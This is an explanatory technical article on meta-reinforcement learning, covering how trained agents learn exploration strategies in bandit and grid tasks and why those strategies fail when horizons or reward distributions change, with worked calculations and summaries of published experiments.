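# Persistence of meta-learned exploration strategies in environments they no longer fit

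## Agents that learn how to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) means training an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. As part of this, the agent learns an exploration strategy, which determines what to try first, how long to keep trying, and when to settle. The strategy suits the tasks the agent was trained on. If the rewards or time limits later change, the agent may keep exploring the same way even though doing so no longer helps.

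The two-armed bandit is about the smallest problem in which this can happen. In a bandit task, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", the agent repeatedly picks one of several levers, or arms, whose average payouts it does not know. Suppose the left arm has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls and the right arm on 1 of 3. The left arm looks better, but three pulls are weak evidence, and the right arm may well be better. Pulling left again is called exploitation, while pulling right is a probe, an action taken for information rather than for immediate reward. Whether the probe is worthwhile depends on how many pulls remain and how the arms of similar machines usually pay out, neither of which is in the record of pulls.

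Researchers score play by regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. Write μ* for the average payout of the best arm and μ(aₜ) for that of the arm pulled at step t. Over T pulls the regret is

R(T) = E[ Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

If the arms give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and the agent pulls the worse one 20 times, its regret is 20 × 0.2 = 4. An agent that settles on the worse arm adds 0.2 to its regret with every pull until it reaches its horizon, or lifetime, which is the number of steps T it has in one task.

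### Four rules written by hand

A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the best average reward so far, so it can drop the best arm after one unlucky pull and never go back. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a simple example in which the agent gets stuck this way with probability 1/4, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

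The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, and the bonus is larger for arms it has pulled less. It pulls the arm with the highest value of (average so far) + √(α log t / n), where t counts all pulls, n counts the pulls of that arm and α is a constant. The bonus of a neglected arm grows until the rule tries that arm again. With a suitable α, regret grows only with the logarithm of the horizon (Lattimore, 2015, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*).

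Thompson sampling was first proposed in 1933 for a problem about clinical trials. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payout, draws one plausible value per arm at every step, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Its probability of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability that the arm is the best, given the evidence. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) give an example with three arms that have paid out on 600 of 1,000 pulls, 400 of 1,000 and 2 of 5. A greedy agent would keep pulling the first arm almost indefinitely. Thompson sampling pulls it 82% of the time and the third arm nearly all the rest, since the second has almost no chance of being the best.

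The Gittins index of an arm is the most a rational player would pay per pull to keep pulling it, with the freedom to stop at any time. The player pulls the arm with the highest index. This strategy is optimal when the game never ends and later rewards are discounted geometrically. With a fixed number of pulls, it is generally only a good approximation. The literature has sometimes got this wrong, and Lattimore gives counterexamples in which the strategy is not optimal.

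### Training a network to find the rule

In 2016 two groups let ordinary reinforcement learning find a rule of this kind instead of designing one. They were Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*. Both used a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from step to step and so has a memory. The recipe goes like this:

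1. Draw a task at random from the training distribution, meaning the collection of training tasks with their frequencies. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment each task was a two-armed bandit whose payout probabilities were independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Let the network act, and at every step feed back its last action and the reward that followed. Without the reward input, performance in that experiment was no better than chance.
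3. Reset the memory when the task ends. In Duan and colleagues' version one task can span several episodes, and the memory then survives from episode to episode but not from task to task.
4. Adjust the network's weights, its permanent parameters, so as to raise the total reward over the whole task.
5. After many tasks, freeze the weights and test the network on new ones.

Outer training slowly sets the network's weights across thousands of tasks (20,000 bandits of 100 pulls each, in Wang and colleagues' case). The inner learner is the procedure the trained network carries out within a single task. Outer training can favour probes because of the fourth step, as a pull that gives up a little reward early on raises the total if it leads to larger gains over the next ninety pulls.

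Once the weights are frozen, the network still changes its behaviour during a task because each reward alters its memory. But the weights determine how rewards alter the memory and how the memory turns into action, so they also determine which arm the network tries first and after how many failures it switches to another. The weights therefore encode an exploration strategy that stays fixed even as the agent learns about the bandit it is playing.

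On new bandits of the kind it had trained on (other kinds are a later matter), Wang and colleagues' network had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling and higher regret than the Gittins index. Those figures average the best five of 100 training runs. Duan and colleagues report total reward, averaged over 1,000 bandits, for several sizes of problem:

| Task | Greedy | UCB | Thompson | Gittins | Trained network |
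|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 380.6 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 402.8 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network does well in short games but falls behind in the largest one. The shortfall seems to come from outer training rather than the network's capacity, because the same architecture matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy the index's moves.

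Training can also produce a specific, purposeful probe. Wang and colleagues built a bandit task with eleven arms and only five pulls. Among the first ten arms, one target arm gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the target moved from task to task. The eleventh arm never gave more than 1, but the size of its reward revealed which arm was the target. On the first pull, the expected reward is 1.4 from any of the first ten arms and only 0.55 from the eleventh, so an agent that looked one step ahead would never pull the eleventh. The trained network pulled it once and then pulled the target arm four times. This strategy earns a total of 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for an agent that tries the first ten arms one after another until it finds the target. UCB and Thompson sampling could not use the information from the eleventh arm.

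### The same thing with transformers

Meta-RL does not require recurrent memory. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) kept the meta-RL set-up but used attention to let the network look up its earlier actions and rewards directly, instead of compressing them into a running state. Transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's language models, can take a long stretch of the agent's history as input.

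Agents can also learn an exploration strategy by imitation. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, from its poor early attempts until it became competent. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because behaviour improves over each history, the transformer must produce behaviour a little better than what it has just seen to predict accurately. On a new task it improves in the same way, with its weights fixed. A comparison model trained only on expert play did poorly on their bandit task.

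Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the best arm from a batch of past pulls. The training objective didn't include exploration, yet the agent explored about as well as the hand-written rules. This is because, after only a few pulls, the best prediction spreads its probability over all the arms that might be best. Picking an arm at random according to those probabilities is Thompson sampling. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) derives the same result in a more general theory that also covers Laskin and colleagues' method.

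In these methods, called in-context reinforcement learning, a transformer improves within a task by reading its own history, with no change to its weights. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* and trace the approach back to the two 2016 papers on recurrent networks. The methods derive the strategy from different sources (total reward, a recorded algorithm, or correct answers), but in each case training fixes it in the weights.

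### What the best strategy depends on

The natural standard for judging such a strategy is the Bayes-optimal policy, which achieves the highest possible average reward for a given task distribution and horizon. It starts with the frequency of each task as its prior, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and explores only to the extent that doing so raises the expected reward over the remaining time.

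A small calculation shows how much hangs on the two givens. Arm A pays 0.6 on every pull, and the agent knows it. Arm B is either a jackpot, which pays 1 every time, or a dud, which pays nothing, and a fraction q of all B arms are jackpots. One pull of B settles the matter. With T pulls left, ignoring B earns 0.6T. Testing it once and then using the better arm earns T if B is a jackpot and 0.6(T − 1) if it is a dud. The expected gain from the test is therefore

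qT + (1 − q) × 0.6(T − 1) − 0.6T = 0.4qT − 0.6(1 − q).

The first term is the extra reward from a possible jackpot, and the second is the loss from a possibly wasted pull. Testing B is worthwhile when T is greater than 1.5(1 − q)/q. The agent sees the same two arms whatever the value of q, but the number of pulls needed to justify the test depends on how common jackpots are. If one B arm in ten is a jackpot, the agent should test B only when it has 14 pulls or more. If half of them are jackpots, two pulls are enough, and if only one in a hundred is, it takes 149.

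Noise makes the calculation harder but doesn't change the principle. Lattimore notes that when one arm's payout is known and the other's is not, the optimal rule compares the known payout with an index for the unknown arm, which depends only on the evidence so far and the number of rounds left. Hand-written rules differ in how they treat the end of the game. The finite-horizon Gittins index falls towards the observed average as the last round approaches, so the player stops exploring when it has no time left to use what it would learn. UCB's index grows during those rounds, and standard Thompson sampling doesn't account for the time left. In Duan and colleagues' five-armed bandit, Thompson sampling does worse than greedy choice with 10 pulls but comfortably better with 500.

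Thompson sampling can also be wasteful in tasks where the agent has to travel. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which an agent looks for a hidden goal on a grid. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps the possible squares in an efficient order. An agent that uses the grid version of Thompson sampling picks one possible square, walks straight to it, then picks another, and crosses much of the same ground again. The Bayes-optimal agent behaves as if it knew the goal from its second episode on, while the Thompson sampling agent needs about six episodes to reach that point.

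Outer training optimises a network's total reward up to the training horizon, averaged over tasks from the training distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one that maximises this average, so training pushes the network towards it. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a network with memory can in principle learn this policy, since the history of actions and rewards contains all the information needed to compute it. How close real networks come is an empirical question. Duan and colleagues saw what looks like an effect of the horizon in small random worlds with ten states and five actions. With only ten episodes per world, their network beat every hand-designed method they tried, and they attributed this to the network having learned to exploit sooner.

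The problem starts with this same target, which has no term for tasks outside the training distribution or for steps beyond the training horizon. Two strategies that get the same reward in training score equally on it, however differently they would behave elsewhere.

### Is the inner learner an optimizer?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define a mesa-optimizer as a model that is produced by an optimization process such as training and is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained inner learner is a candidate because it finds better actions within each task using a procedure learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Hubinger and colleagues cite *RL²* as evidence that recurrent networks can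 learn optimization algorithms.

Exploring well does not show that a network meets the definition, though, because the definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and a network could explore well by running through a fixed set of learned responses to sequences of rewards. Moeini and colleagues mention a roughly similar hypothesis about the early recurrent agents, that the network identifies which training task the current one most resembles and then acts as if it were in that task. Whether or not it searches internally, a network could carry an old exploration strategy into a new environment.

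### Three ways for exploration to go wrong

An agent over-explores when it keeps probing even though the information is worth less than what it gives up to get it. In the jackpot problem with one jackpot in ten, an agent that trained with 100 pulls per task should have learned to test arm B. If it then gets only five pulls and still tests B, it loses 0.34 on average.

Premature stopping means settling on an option before finding a better one that was worth looking for. An agent that trained on the same problem with five pulls should have learned never to pull B. If it still avoids B when it has 100 pulls, it gives up 3.46 on average. Without pulling B, it gets no evidence of its mistake.

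Fixed probing means repeating a learned search pattern whether or not it is informative in the current task. The agent from the eleven-armed bandit would be doing this if it still pulled the eleventh arm first in every game after the experimenter had moved the clue to the fourth arm.

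## What makes training produce exploration, or none

Outer training favours a probe only when the probe raises the total reward of the training tasks. In the jackpot problem, we can calculate exactly when that happens. To simplify the algebra, suppose the known arm A now gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. Each task lasts H pulls, and arm B is still a jackpot with probability q and a dud otherwise. The figures that follow are illustrative calculations, not experimental results.

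### When a probe pays

An agent that ignores B earns 0.5H. By the same reasoning as before, trying B first is worth, on average,

qH + (1 − q) × 0.5(H − 1),

which exceeds 0.5H by 0.5[q(H + 1) − 1]. Trying B therefore pays exactly when

q > 1/(H + 1).

With one pull, the threshold is 1/2, which amounts to the greedy rule of picking the arm with the higher expected payout. The threshold falls to 1/10 with nine pulls and to about 1/100 with a hundred.

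Suppose one B arm in ten is a jackpot. The average earnings are then:

| Policy | H = 100 | H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Try B first | 54.55 | 1.2 |
| Never try B | 50 | 1.5 |

An agent trained successfully on the long tasks tries B, while one trained successfully on the short tasks doesn't. If each is then given the other's tasks, the long-task agent loses a fifth of the possible earnings by over-exploring, and the short-task agent loses 4.55 on average by not trying B. A wasted pull loses at most 0.5 here, however long the task, but the loss from never trying B grows with every pull added to the task.

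The same thing can happen when the horizon stays fixed and only the frequency of jackpots changes. If H is still 100 but only one B arm in 200 is a jackpot (q = 0.005), trying B earns 49.75 on average and never trying it earns 50, so the best policy never tries B. On tasks where half the B arms are jackpots, that policy still earns 50, while an agent that tried B would average 74.75.

In *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds*, Dimitrakakis derives a more general condition for exploring over a finite horizon, which reduces to the same threshold with the jackpot numbers. According to Dimitrakakis, the worse-looking arm can be worth trying only if the agent is uncertain enough that this arm might be better, cares about more than the next reward, and can find out quickly whether it is. The jackpot problem makes the last condition as easy as possible to meet.

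When payouts are noisy, one pull is no longer enough to tell whether an arm is good. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) analyzes a choice between a safe arm and a risky arm that is either good or bad on average. The optimal player pulls the risky arm as long as the probability that it is good stays above a cut-off, then switches permanently to the safe arm. (Gaussian bandits have a comparable boundary between tasks where learning is worthwhile and tasks where it isn't.) Giving up on an arm permanently can therefore be part of the best policy, but it becomes a mistake when the player's cut-off or starting probability comes from a different set of tasks.

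### Exploration from reward alone

The threshold formula gives the conditions under which exploration would be worth learning, but not whether a network will learn it without the explicit bonus for novelty or randomness that many reinforcement learning methods add. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, argue that exploration helps only because an agent meets similar situations again, and that without retries a greedy policy is optimal. In their example, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the second arm is the good one with probability 0.75. An agent with a single draw should always take the second arm. If it makes two independent draws and only the better one counts, the best policy, even with no exploration bonus, is to take the second arm with probability 0.75 on each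 draw, which raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.81.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether exploration can emerge in agents trained on reward alone. They expected it to emerge under three conditions: the same environment recurs, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and training credits an action with rewards from later episodes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The agent played a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a grid where it has to reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more the sooner it arrives.

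After every episode the experimenters replaced the environment with probability 1/n, so an environment lasted n episodes on average. The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an oracle that always plays optimally. Each later row differs from the first in one way.

| Setting | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| n = 30, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| n = 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
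| n = 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| n = 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |

In the first setting, the agent did better on the bandit than Thompson sampling, a hand-written exploration rule that scored 0.614. Frozen Lake needs a longer memory because its episodes are longer.

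Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration vanishes when environments don't recur or the agent lacks memory. However, they measure reward, which would fall in these conditions even if the agent kept exploring. When an environment lasts one episode, nothing the agent learns about it can help later, and Thompson sampling's reward fell there too, to −0.066. Similarly, an agent with too little memory may explore but forget what it finds. The results therefore show clearly that exploration stops being useful, but are weaker evidence that the agent stops exploring.

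The experimenters set the weight of later episodes to zero, so that training credited each action only with the reward from its own episode. By the jackpot calculation, such an agent should behave as if H were 1. The score fell from 0.670 to 0.408 in Frozen Lake but barely changed on the bandit, which surprised the experimenters.

Rentschler and Roberts call their proposed explanation "pseudo-Thompson sampling". A network trained on immediate reward would normally predict each arm's average payout. If its predictions instead varied with irrelevant details of the history, roughly in proportion to its uncertainty, then picking the highest prediction would resemble Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts ran the agent repeatedly on the same bandit, each time after a different record of random play. Its choices varied a lot between runs at first and became more uniform as evidence came in.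 That fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the variation matched each arm's probability of being best. Similar performance wouldn't show this either, since Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, found that transformers trained by a different method failed tests of Bayesian sampling even where they performed about as well as Thompson sampling.

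A simpler possibility is that greedy choice alone produces some exploration. If all three arms look equally good at the start, an agent that maximizes only the next reward will still try another arm after a failure, because the failure makes the arm it just pulled look worse than the untried ones. In Duan and colleagues' five-armed bandit with 500 pulls, greedy play earned 94% as much as the Gittins index. But the same greedy agent would never try arm B in the jackpot problem with q = 0.1, because the safe arm looks better from the first pull. The bandit result is probably better evidence about tasks where trying something new sacrifices no expected immediate reward than about exploration in general.

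Giving later episodes more credit doesn't always improve results. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task and varied the weight given to rewards from the next attempt. A weight of 0.6 worked best in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and in a simulated web shop, while 0.9 worked best in Minesweeper.

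### How training gets stuck

Training can fail to produce exploration even when exploring would increase reward over a long horizon. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) traces this failure to two properties of a task: exploring lowers immediate reward, and it makes up for the loss only if the agent then reliably uses what it finds. At the start of training, the agent's network has random weights and can't do this, so the agent earns less when it explores, and training makes exploration rarer. The agent then gets too little practice at using discoveries to become good at it, and it settles into never exploring.

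The jackpot problem shows how strict the second property can be. When q = 0.1 and H = 100, a competent agent should try B. Suppose an agent tries B first, and on each later pull acts on the result with probability c and otherwise picks an arm at random. With c = 0 it earns 29.8 on average, compared with 50 for always pulling A. It does better than always pulling A only if c is above about 0.82. Always pulling A requires no memory, so training can easily find that policy before the agent uses its memory reliably enough to do better.

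Norman and Clune built three kinds of task to test the explanation:

- A bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays 0.5. Across bandits, the average payouts of the other nine follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a typical arm is worse than the first but the best of nine is usually much better.
- A "dark treasure room", a nine-by-nine grid with eight hidden objects worth between −4 and 2. The agent sees only its own coordinates and has ten episodes of nine steps each.
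- A maze with three visible goals. Each goal has a 30% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pays −1, and the agent can't tell which by looking.

In the treasure room, a newly found object is worth −1 on average. One object in three has a positive value, averaging 1, so each later opportunity to return to a good object adds 1/3 on average. Finding an object is therefore worthwhile only if the agent makes proper use of more than three later episodes, out of nine at most. In the maze, visiting an unknown goal loses 0.4 on average but gains 0.3 for each episode left, so the visit is worth 0.5 in the first of the four episodes, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. A perfect agent would stop visiting unknown goals in the third episode and would earn at most 0.64 in total.

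They compared their own method, First-Explore, with three established methods that train a single policy on total reward: RL², the recurrent method of Duan and colleagues; VariBAD, which adds an explicit estimate of which task the agent is in; and HyperX, which adds a bonus for novel situations and fades it to zero during training. They also made versions of the bandit and the treasure room in which exploring loses no reward on average. The figures are mean total rewards over five training runs.

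| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not compared | not compared |
| Bandit, first arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not compared | not compared |
| Treasure room, objects worth −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure room, objects worth 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the bandits whose first arm pays 0.5, four of the five RL² runs earned exactly 50, so they must have pulled the first arm every time. Judging by the average, the fifth run earned about 80. On the same bandits, UCB earned 116.8 and Thompson sampling earned 123.3. The RL² and VariBAD agents hardly moved in the treasure room and turned in place in the maze.

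The comparison between the two bandits is the most informative. Raising the first arm's payout from 0 to 0.5 can only make the task more rewarding, yet it halved the reward RL² earned. So RL² can learn to explore a ten-armed bandit, but a tempting safe option is enough to stop it. Comparisons between First-Explore and the other methods are harder to interpret because First-Explore also used a transformer and its own training procedure. It did better even in the harmless versions of the tasks, so some of its advantage must have other causes.

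Norman and Clune write that these methods fail no matter how long they train. Their evidence comes mainly from the treasure room, where RL² and VariBAD settled on staying still almost at once, and a HyperX run ten times as long also ended up staying still. On the bandit, RL² was still improving after ten hours, so they trained it for forty.

The paper presents this problem as previously unrecognised, but *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) had already described a similar one. In what they call a "chicken-and-egg problem", an agent can't tell that information is valuable until it can use it, and can't learn to use it until it gathers it. In their grid world, coloured buses led to different places in each task, and the agent had one episode to explore before the episode that counted. Agents trained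 with two of the existing methods earned exactly the reward an agent could get without exploring, because they walked to the goal and never learned where the buses went.

One of those two methods was a variant of RL² that leaves the early episodes unrewarded, so the agent loses no reward by exploring in them. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) recommends this remedy, from earlier work by Stadie and colleagues, for the collapse into greedy behaviour. This wasn't enough in Liu and colleagues' experiment, presumably because the agent still couldn't use what it might have found.

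Total-reward training can still teach an agent to make a probe that lowers its immediate reward. Wang and colleagues' network learned to pull the eleventh arm, which gave up an expected 0.85 in reward on the first pull. The clue was so valuable that the probe raises total reward even if the agent acts on it only about 6% of the time and otherwise picks among the first ten arms at random. But how reliably the agent must use what it finds can't fully explain when training fails. In a milder treasure room, where the agent needed to use its discovery in just over one of the nine later episodes, RL², VariBAD and HyperX still averaged less than 1, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore.

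Rentschler and Roberts' agent learned to explore, apparently for two reasons. Neither of their tasks had a safe option that gave more reward than trying something new. They also trained the agent on recorded random play, so it kept seeing the results of every action, whichever ones it preferred. An agent that gathers its own training data stops seeing those results as soon as it begins to avoid exploring.

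### Training two policies instead of one

First-Explore removes the penalty on exploration by splitting the agent in two. An explore policy gathers information and an exploit policy tries to earn as much as possible in a single episode. They share one network apart from its final layer. During training they take turns in the same environment:

1. The explore policy plays an episode, which joins the record that both policies can read.
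2. The exploit policy reads the record and plays one episode of its own. That episode doesn't join the record.
3. If the exploit policy matches or beats its best earlier result, training makes its actions in that episode more likely.
4. If it beats its best earlier result, training also makes the preceding exploratory actions more likely.

An episode can count as a success even if it loses points, because the explore policy's own rewards are not counted. The exploit policy is poor early in training, but this no longer reduces exploration.

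Neither policy earns a high total reward by itself. After training, the experimenters combine them by exploring for the first k episodes and exploiting for the rest, choosing the k that earns the most in new environments. On the bandit, where an episode is one pull, the agent's average reward stayed near zero for about ten pulls and then jumped almost to the best possible level. Thompson sampling and UCB shifted from exploring to exploiting more gradually and earned less.

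Someone who knew that the horizon had changed could choose a new k, the number of episodes the agent spends exploring, without retraining. A single trained policy doesn't allow this. However, the agent won't change k by itself. It explores for k episodes even if it finds an excellent option in the first, and its search pattern still comes from the training tasks.

Norman and Clune point out two further weaknesses. First, the explore policy learns only to help the very next exploit episode, and searches that are each best in the short run can work poorly as a series. They compare this to exploring a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Spiralling outwards covers the most new ground on the first day but forces the walker to cross old ground on the second, whereas exploring one quarter of the plain each day avoids this. Second, because the explore policy's own losses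 don't count against it, a penalty for dangerous actions would hardly affect it, and a cooking robot trained this way might try out mistakes that hurt someone.

### Two agents that never explore

Two agents play the jackpot problem with 100 pulls, and neither ever pulls arm B. One trained where q was 0.005, so ignoring B was the best strategy it could have learned. The other trained where q was 0.1 but got stuck before it could make use of a jackpot. In any new task, they make the same moves and each earn 50.

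The two agents behave alike, but we can distinguish them by comparing their scores with the best possible on their training tasks. The first agent's 50 is the best possible score on its tasks, while the second agent scores 4.55 below the best possible on its tasks. In larger tasks the best possible score is often unknown, but finding one rule that scores higher than the agent proves that training failed. The RL² runs that earned 50 on Norman and Clune's bandit failed, since Thompson sampling earned more than twice as much on the same machines. Failing to find a better rule doesn't prove that training succeeded, because one may still exist.

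In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) built a task in which an agent pays for clues about a hidden answer and decides when to stop and guess. The task is small enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. Before looking at the trained transformer, they listed histories on which the optimal policy and other plausible strategies would act differently. They then measured which strategy the transformer's choices on those histories came closest to. The comparison can distinguish an agent that stops early because another clue isn't worth its price, as the optimal policy would, from one that never learned to value clues. The test identifies the closest candidate strategy but doesn't show how the network computes its choices.

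The two agents need different remedies. The first already earns the most its training tasks allow, so a better training method wouldn't change its policy. Only different tasks or a longer horizon would make trying B worthwhile. The second needs a better training method on the same tasks. This difference also matters when an experiment moves a trained agent to a new environment and finds that it doesn't explore. An agent of the first kind has kept a strategy that fitted its training tasks but no longer fits. If the agent is of the second kind, its strategy never fitted, so the change of environment isn't the cause.

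## When the time available changes

Changing the time limit is the simplest way to turn a good exploration strategy into a bad one, because everything else about the tasks can stay the same. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied this case theoretically and in trained networks. They started from the biological question of which behaviours an animal should inherit and which it should learn. Using outer training to represent evolution, they found that an agent with a short life may do best to follow an instinct even where it could learn something better, because its life would end before the gains from learning made up for the time spent on it.

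### One safe arm and one uncertain arm

In their bandit, the safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain arm's mean reward, μ, varies between tasks, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Within a task, the rewards from single pulls of that arm vary around μ with standard deviation σl. If σp is 1, the uncertain arm is better in about 16% of tasks.

Suppose the agent has T pulls. It pulls the uncertain arm n times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. The best n is the one that maximizes

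−n + E[ (T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0) ].

Each exploratory pull costs 1 on average, which gives the first term. The second term is what the agent expects from the remaining T − n pulls. They earn μ each if its estimate μ̂ of the uncertain arm comes out positive, and nothing otherwise. The estimate is

μ̂ = (−1/σp² + n r̄/σl²) / (1/σp² + n/σl²),

a weighted average of −1, which is the expected payout before any pulls, and r̄, the average of the n pulls. The noisier the pulls, the more of them it takes to move the estimate away from −1.

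The table shows the expected total reward for σp = 1 and σl = 2. These are illustrative calculations from the formula, not experimental results.

| Exploratory pulls | T = 100 | T = 200 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.61 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −1.04 | −0.07 | 7.74 |
| 5 | −2.05 | 1.05 | 25.88 |
| 17 | −11.99 | −5.95 | 42.33 |

The best number of exploratory pulls is 0 for the shortest lifetime, 5 for the middle one and 17 for the longest. With these values, it stays at 0 up to a lifetime of 163 pulls and jumps to 4 at 164. A single noisy pull gives up as much expected reward as any other but almost never changes the agent's decision, because it would have to return more than 4, which happens about 1.3% of the time. Five pulls together make the estimate positive about 9% of the time. A little exploration can therefore be worse than none, even when a moderate amount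 is best.

Lange and Sprekeler found the same sharp boundary between learning and not learning across many values of σp and σl. Not learning is best when the tasks differ so little that the uncertain arm is hardly ever better, or when the pulls are so noisy that the agent would run out of time before finding out whether it is. A longer lifetime enlarges the region where learning is best. The formula slightly understates the value of exploring because it fixes n in advance and so doesn't let the agent stop exploring after a very bad first pull.

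### Networks on either side of the boundary

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks with the RL² recipe on bandits from across this range. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits whose uncertain arm averaged exactly −1, so pulling it gave up reward on average. The networks largely matched the theory. Some explored first and then committed, while others took the safe arm throughout, and the boundary between the two behaviours shifted with the lifetime as the formula predicts.

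The networks also differed in their internal state, which serves as their memory. In a network that had learned to explore, the state settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. In a network from the other side of the boundary, it settled into a single pattern, and the network chose the safe arm even when the uncertain arm was better.

Near the boundary, the same training tasks can produce either kind of network. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks there, and some explored while others never did. They attribute the split to several local maxima, meaning strategies that no small change would improve. In the table, an agent with 200 pulls earns 0 if it never explores and 1.05 if it explores five times, but less than 0 if it explores only once or twice. Training that improves a network in small steps can therefore get stuck at never exploring.

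Their training schedule may have added to this. Networks learned poorly if training gave full weight to distant rewards from the start, so Lange and Sprekeler began with a discount factor of 0.4, at which a reward two steps away counts for only 16% of its value, and gradually raised it to 0.999. Exploration therefore added little to the objective early in training. A bonus for random choices did encourage exploration, but they phased it out during training.

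Two networks from the same training can thus look equally good but perform very differently over a longer lifetime. Making four exploratory pulls instead of none earns only 0.02 more at 164 pulls, a difference that would be hard to detect in training, but 21 more at 1,000 pulls. Lange and Sprekeler warn against drawing conclusions from averages over many trained networks. In the bandit, for example, if half the networks explore eight times and half never explore, the average is four exploratory pulls, which doesn't describe any of them.

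### Small, medium and large rewards

The bandit agent has only one thing to find out. For a richer choice, Lange and Sprekeler built a six-by-six grid with three hidden rewards:

- A small reward, which sits in the same place in every task.
- A medium reward, which can be in any of five places.
- A large reward, which can be in any of eleven places along the far edges.

The agent starts in the bottom left corner and returns there each time it reaches a reward. It can't see the rewards, so it has to find the medium and large ones by walking into them. Once it knows where a reward is, it can collect that reward repeatedly for the rest of its life.

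Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward again and again. Agents trained with longer lifetimes first searched the possible locations of the medium reward, and those trained with still longer lifetimes looked for the large reward. Lange and Sprekeler illustrate the three strategies with agents trained on lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps, all tested for 100 steps. The agent trained on 10 steps still went for the small reward, even though it had ten times as many steps as in training. This is a very pure case of premature stopping, because the agent settles without searching at all.

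The long-lifetime agents were quite flexible within a task. After finding the large reward, they returned to it by a shorter route than the one they took while exploring. When too few steps remained for another trip, they switched to the small reward nearby. So an agent can adjust its behaviour to the time left in a lifetime of the length it trained on and still fail to adjust when that length changes.

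Lange and Sprekeler also tested agents across a range of lifetimes and measured each agent's average reward per step. This average fell as the test lifetime moved away from the training lifetime, in either direction. They note that engineers may train a robot with a short horizon so that it adapts quickly and doesn't damage itself, but this pushes training towards agents that explore too little to find the best policy.

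The agents had a clock, an input that ran from −1 at the start of life to 1 at the end. It gave the fraction of life that had passed but not the number of steps left, so at the halfway mark an agent could have 5 steps left or 50.

### What a longer test can and can't show

An agent can also do badly on a longer test for reasons unrelated to exploration. Zintgraf and colleagues saw RL²'s performance drop between episodes in a task where a simulated cheetah has to run at an unknown target speed. They suggest that resetting the cheetah to a standstill may disturb the network's memory so much that it no longer represents the task. Alternatively, once the cheetah is running at the right speed, the network may stop inferring the target because it can use the cheetah's current speed instead, and then lose that information at the reset.

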